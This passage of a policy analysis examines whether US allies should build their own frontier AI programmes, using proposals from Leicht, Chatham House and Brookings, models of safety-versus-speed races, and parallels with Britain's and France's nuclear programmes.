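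No single ally could afford this, so Leicht proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they depend on American security guarantees or have good prospects of a deal with Washington. Governments would own the project, as with the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell shares later. It would hire most of its engineers from American laboratories, partly for what they know. If everything went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

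The chips are the project's weak point because it would buy them from Nvidia, and the US government could forbid the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to respond to such a ban by withholding ASML's machines and other supplies that American chip production needs. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby on the project's behalf. He admits that the threat is highly risky and would use up leverage that could otherwise help allies secure access.

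Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of a company that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States restricts its best models, a follower can't learn from them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't restrict them, allies can buy them. This is a good argument about the two extremes, but in June 2026 the US government took a course between them. It withdrew two models and later allowed them back, while older ones stayed available. A European model some months behind would have been a useful backup during the interruption, and might have weakened the threat of another.

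Leicht himself does not expect governments to fund the project, which he proposes partly to show how much "sovereignty" would cost. He describes access deals and closer ties with American companies as the best option for now.

### The case for specialising or pooling

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, starts from the view that the EU will not become a frontier leader. It offers middle powers four other routes: specialise in something the leaders need, as ASML does, align with one superpower in return for guaranteed access, share resources with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind for over $500 million as a warning, since DeepMind now builds Google's frontier models, and recommends that governments have the power to block such sales.

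Each route leaves some dependence. Alignment, for instance, depends on the chosen superpower staying willing to supply its allies, and the order of 12 June came four months after the paper. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that Britain and Canada can accept this dependence, because a model close to the best is good enough for most uses if businesses and armed forces adopt it.

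taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* quotes similar advice from Björn Ommer of Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University. He would invest in AI for factories and machines, where Germany has companies and data that others lack, and he says chasing the largest language models will not bring sovereignty.

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system and may reject a Chinese supplier whatever the price. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give investors a reason to lend. Brookings prefers this focus partly because China is already strong in ordinary robotics, where it accounted for more than half of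 the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

This plan is less ambitious than Leicht's but not much cheaper. Brookings estimates that it would take several hundred billion dollars over several years and concedes that existing European and national programmes can provide only tens of billions. EU rules require every member state to agree to the long-term budget, and new common borrowing would probably face lawsuits. The plan's advantage is that a coalition that raised only a third of the money could still run secure AI in its hospitals and railways, while a frontier project with a third of its funding might produce only another model that trails the leaders.

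The two plans also differ over how to handle Washington. Brookings says allies should stress that each side needs the other, and should not use their chipmaking machines and materials as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. But even a cautious coalition might meet American resistance. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains that the EU joined in June. Under the draft, members may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a European, Japanese and Korean project. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would ever send the letter.

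## How allied programmes change the race

US allies hardly affect the race with China yet. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, based on Epoch AI's data and a looser definition of "frontier" than "the most capable". Chinese organisations made 79 of them, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. If European, British or Canadian programmes came much closer to the frontier, they could become another competitor or strengthen the American side, depending partly on how Washington treated them.

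### One more competitor

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make their race more dangerous. With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind, and each team has less chance of winning unless it takes risks. At an enmity of 0.9, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster (a higher *µ* means that skill counts for more and skipping precautions for less):

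| What the teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, three teams | *µ* = 2, two teams | *µ* = 2, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 44% | 63% | 0% | 26% |
| Only their own | 65% | 73% | 30% | 46% |
| Everybody's | 63% | 72% | 38% | 50% |

An extra team can lower the risk in only one case, when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.9, a third team lowers the risk once *µ* is above about 4.6, but by then the risk is below 6 percent.

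These figures assume that the newcomer is as likely as any other team to be in the lead, and that each team would be equally unhappy to see any of its rivals win. Neither assumption fits Europe, which is well behind and would presumably much rather see the United States win than China. A three-team example can allow for both differences, but it goes beyond the paper and considers each trailing team separately, ignoring how the two would respond to each other.

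In the two-team race, the leader can choose a safety level of up to the gap divided by the enmity without tempting the laggard to overtake. With two laggards, it has to respect the lower of the two limits:

| Laggard | Gap | Enmity | Leader's highest safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ally, far behind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 (no cap) |
| Ally, close behind | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
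| Ally, close behind and estranged | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The distant ally makes no difference, because China already limits the leader's safety level to 0.5. The close ally imposes the same limit as China despite its much lower enmity. If the close ally's enmity then doubles, perhaps after a trade war or another sudden loss of access to US models, the leader's safety level halves. The ally would then put more pressure on the leader to hurry than China does, while still being less than half as hostile as China.

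If complete safety would add a year to development, a gap of 0.6 is about seven months and a gap of 0.1 is about five weeks. Mistral's planned computing power would leave it roughly eight months behind, so Mistral would not limit American caution in this example. Other American companies are more likely to limit it. A US competitor six weeks behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.25, would also limit the leader's caution to 0.5.

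In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the paper's model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger portion goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

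When more than a certain number of firms compete, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to hurt it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

A European programme would bring new money into the race, but it would also compete with American companies for engineers and chips, whose supply can't grow quickly even with more money. Leicht warns that Nvidia might not have enough chips for all its best customers. In the Bueno de Mesquita model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work, but they increase it when there are many.

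Extra companies also make the race more dangerous in Gan's model. If every new company adds its own full share of danger, companies may put less of their compute into capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Experiments, including the races between language models that Pham and colleagues ran, have not yet confirmed such results.

In all these models, the newcomer wants to win. But a government that wants AI for its hospitals and armed forces may care more about keeping access to it than about coming first.

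### Would an ally cut corners to catch up?

Stafford and colleagues write in an aside that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, while Russia might. The claim follows from the role of enmity in their model. They did not test it on a race with two allies and an adversary, but Britain's nuclear programme offers a historical test.

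Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb projects in 1943 under the Quebec Agreement. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the US from sharing atomic secrets even with allies. British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier. In January 1947, a week after the act took effect, a British cabinet committee decided to build a bomb.

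British ministers feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would stop being a great power, and they resented losing what they considered a joint discovery. Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, found that the idea of an independent deterrent had already taken hold during the war. The cut-off therefore probably settled a decision Britain might have made anyway.

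Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, hoping to win back American cooperation. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, and Britain was behind again. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the US government keener to work with its allies, and in November Britain got its own hydrogen bomb to work. The two governments signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1958, 12 years after the McMahon Act.

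There is little sign that Britain's nuclear programme made Americans hurry. But Britain itself cut corners, even though it was not trying to beat the United States. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale caught fire and spread radioactive material over Britain and parts of Europe. The fire began during a maintenance procedure, but engineers had earlier trimmed the cooling fins on the reactor's fuel cartridges to make more plutonium. Ministers also wanted a successful hydrogen bomb test before an international ban could prevent one.

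Stafford and colleagues may be right that an ally won't take risks to stop its friend from winning, but they may be wrong to expect it to be careful, because it can also rush to meet a deadline, gain prestige or become worth cooperating with. According to Leicht, allied AI programmes do face a deadline, because they can acquire American methods by hiring American researchers, and this will work less well as US laboratories share less information internally.

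France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris. Their doubts had grown in 1956, when US pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. Britain responded to Suez by moving closer to Washington, while France sought more independence and left NATO's military command in 1966. Allies can therefore have little enmity towards each other and still not rely on their alliance.

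### Leaks and open-weight models

A new programme also gives Chinese developers another source to learn from. An open-weight European model that trails the Chinese ones would give them little beyond the occasional new technique. But releasing the weights of a frontier model would immediately give them capabilities that American companies had offered only through paid, filtered services.

Allied programmes could also spread American methods by hiring people from US laboratories, which Leicht describes as "somewhat legal industrial espionage". A researcher who moved to Paris could bring a technique that an American company had never published, and the new employer might then publish it. Gan points out that published findings reach foreign rivals as well as domestic ones, so openness among allies could make the race between them less intense but shorten the US lead over China.

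More frontier developers also mean more places to steal model weights from. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of two loses them is 19 percent. An ally with weaker security would add more risk than this, but one whose models trail those of both the US and China would add almost none, since China would have little reason to steal them.

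The United States lost atomic bomb secrets through an ally. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to the Los Alamos laboratory as part of the British mission and passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Another British physicist, Alan Nunn May, worked on the joint project in Canada, and his arrest for spying in February 1946 helped persuade Congress to end nuclear cooperation with Britain. The leaks reduced the American lead and damaged the alliance, and the loss of cooperation led Britain to start its own nuclear programme.

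### ASML as leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which gives the Netherlands more influence over the race than any European AI model has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China. This is probably the largest contribution any European ally makes to the US lead, because it limits the compute available to Chinese developers.

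Leicht proposes that the allies threaten to withhold ASML's machines if Washington stops Nvidia from supplying an allied frontier project. If Japan and South Korea joined, the allies could withhold memory chips too. He thinks this would work better than earlier ideas for using ASML as leverage, because the whole coalition would back the threat and it would also put pressure on Nvidia.

The plan depends on Americans not taking the project seriously. Leicht assumes they would rather tolerate a European effort they dismiss than risk their own chip supply. He also expects Washington to reconsider once the project starts to succeed, so this protection would weaken when the allies most needed it.

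Carrying out the threat would shorten the American lead over China. The effect would be slow because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. If it eventually left US developers with a quarter less compute than they would otherwise have had, the lead would shrink by about six weeks, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. The allies' own project would suffer too, because its chips come from the same factories. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML relies on American parts, including light-source components from California.

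Allies could instead threaten to let ASML sell to China. Those sales would shorten the US lead more directly and harm the allies' own security. Either threat is useful only as long as the allies don't have to carry it out.

Britain once had a comparable asset, a share in the uranium that it and the United States were buying together from the Belgian Congo. In 1948 it let the United States take most of the ore and received only limited technical information in return. Full cooperation resumed ten years later, after Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb. ASML's position is stronger because its machines have no substitute, whereas uranium had other sources. But the British case suggests that a country may gain less from controlling an input than from being able to build the finished product.

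### A shared lead

Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. Joint projects can also reduce enmity. If the United States and its allies built frontier AI together, there would be one fewer possible competitor, and the allies' resources would add to the American lead.

The extra resources would make only a small difference. On the Institute for Progress's figures, if allies increased US compute by a fifth, the lead over China would grow by a little under a month. In the three-team example, with complete safety again taking a year, this would raise the limit that China sets on the leader's safety from 0.5 to about 0.58. If China felt more threatened by a united bloc and its enmity rose from 0.9 to 1, the limit would fall to 0.52.

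Allies could contribute more if American developers had chips but nowhere to run them. Leicht lists places where new data centres could get power quickly, including nuclear plants in France and Finland, areas with renewable energy in Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and former industrial sites in Germany. Those sites would be more useful to a shared programme than European money, which US technology companies hardly need.

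An ally's bargaining position can weaken quickly. In 1940 a British scientist visiting America found its atomic project smaller and less advanced than Britain's. A year later, Britain did not answer an American offer to combine the two projects. By July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have nothing to offer. Britain joined in 1943 as the junior partner, on terms that let the United States restrict Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

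Leicht proposes a coalition project that would merge only the allies' programmes, so it would still compete with the United States. He expects Washington to try to break it up by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent a breakup, he wants governments to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that a member that left could not take them back.

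### A voice for restraint

An ally with a stake in frontier AI might use that stake to argue for caution. It could gain influence by sharing in decisions, testing other countries' models, or running a careful programme of its own.

Allies find it hard to keep a share in decisions. The Quebec Agreement required Britain and the United States to obtain each other's consent before using an atomic bomb. The British veto lasted just over two years. In November 1945, once the war was over and the Americans no longer needed British help, a new memorandum reduced the requirement to a duty to consult.

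Testing requires less of the leader. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and companies have some reason to cooperate because the institute finds flaws they can fix. The EU can also set conditions for selling in its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but a company can keep a model out of Europe or use it only in-house.

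Bueno de Mesquita and two other economists find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to the University of Chicago, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care. The university says Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. The economists also argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

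Gan is less hopeful. In his model, competitors only partly follow one company's restraint, and their response depends on how the prize is divided. A cautious ally would probably also have to be close enough to the frontier for its choices to matter, and an ally that spent hundreds of billions to get there might no longer want to slow down. Mistral has already refused to support the American calls for pacing.

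An ally that wants to keep going need not wreck a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the follower keeps racing until it draws level with the leader. A European programme could do the same during an American slowdown if it agreed to stop at that point. Allies could also help by doing more safety research, but this cannot replace an agreement. In one version of the model, racing would remain a stable outcome even if safety knowledge advanced almost as fast as the firms could develop AI at full speed.

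Allied programmes can make an agreement with the adversary harder to reach. France refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union demanded that British and French missiles count towards any limit on medium-range missiles in Europe, though the treaty the superpowers signed in 1987 left them out. China would have a similar reason to ask about European models if these were near the frontier, because a limit on US companies would achieve little if an ally could continue their work.

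### Persuading allies not to build

The United States tried to prevent most of its allies from getting nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) describes how it combined alliances and security guarantees with treaties, sanctions and even preventive military action. He argues that Washington used these strategies on both friends and enemies to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action.

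West Germany relied on American protection and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s after Washington threatened the security relationship between the two countries. In both cases the United States could offer protection that would have been hard to match with a small national arsenal, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection.

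*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, explains the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an exchange of technology for restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union had at first agreed only to forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including some that could soon have built a bomb, objected to a permanent division between those with weapons and those without. The final 1968 text therefore promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

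Their model applies the same exchange to AI. A leader shares its older discoveries as long as the laggard does no research. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has no reason to share.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard can work where paying it to stop racing fails. A laggard that takes money and stops doing research falls further behind. Suppose the leader will stop paying once the gap reaches ten steps, because the laggard can then no longer threaten it. The laggard foresees this and starts racing at nine, so the leader stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies to every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge can avoid this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks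 its promise.

Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works. Access to an American model over the internet works this way. They did not model this arrangement, but it seems to have the same weakness as money. An ally that gave up its own research for access would gradually lose the ability to build a substitute, and the United States would have less to fear from cutting it off.

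An ally could take a middle course in AI by keeping researchers, data centres and a backup model some months behind the frontier, which would give Washington a reason to keep its word. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a similar spectrum between having no nuclear capability and having a secure arsenal, which includes states that stop at the threshold or keep their options open.

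The nuclear comparison has limits. Civilian nuclear help may not prevent proliferation, since some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving it were more likely to seek weapons. A modest arsenal can also deter a country with a much larger one, so Britain and France could stop trying to catch up once they had enough bombs. Being second in AI may offer no such security, and the AI race never ends. Leicht thinks reaching the frontier would help his coalition "for about three months" unless it could also sell products and pay for the next model.

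AI also spreads differently from nuclear weapons. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on ordinary data-centre chips, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. But an ally today can't make its own advanced AI chips, while Britain could build its own reactors after 1946. The United States could therefore stop an allied AI programme more easily than it could have stopped the British bomb, but would find it harder to contain a finished model.

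### Comparing the policies

Washington and its allies have several options, which affect the lead over China and the pressure to hurry in different ways:

| Policy | Gap with China | Pressure to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to US models | Little change, though more foreign users create more chances for distillation | Falls if allies believe the guarantee |
| Joint programme with the United States | Grows by almost a month if allies add a fifth to US compute | Falls among allies, but may rise in China |
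| Allied veto over new models | Shrinks when allies use it, unless China slows too | Falls if the veto covers every US company |
| Allied inspection | Little change if inspections are quick | Falls slightly if inspectors can reassure competitors |
| Allies build alone | Shrinks by about two weeks if they take a tenth of US developers' chips, and by more if frontier work leaks | Little change while they are far behind, but rises if they get close, especially after a quarrel |

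If Washington leaves allies to build AI alone, it will have less influence over them if they get close to the frontier, even though this approach seems harmless while they are far behind. A joint programme avoids this problem and gives allies some say in safety. It would be the hardest option to agree on, because the United States would have to share control of its most valuable technology for a fairly small gain over China.

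Giving allies a veto would do the most for caution if they used it well. But an American government that refuses to slow its own companies is unlikely to let France or Germany do so. Inspection is more realistic because Britain already does some of it and the United States wouldn't have to give up any decisions. Other allies could take part, which would also let them learn sooner what American models can do.

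Guaranteeing allies access to US models is the easiest way to weaken their motive for a rival programme, but the order of 12 June 2026 made any such guarantee harder to believe. Leicht doubts that economic ties can constrain the present administration at all. A promise not to withdraw models that allied hospitals and ministries already use would be narrower and easier to keep than a promise of access to every new model.

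The form of the promise matters too. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a private note extending atomic cooperation beyond the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the note did not bind his successor. When the British raised it that June, American officials couldn't find their copy, which turned up years later. The 1958 agreement was a published treaty. Congress had changed the law to allow it, and it is still in force.
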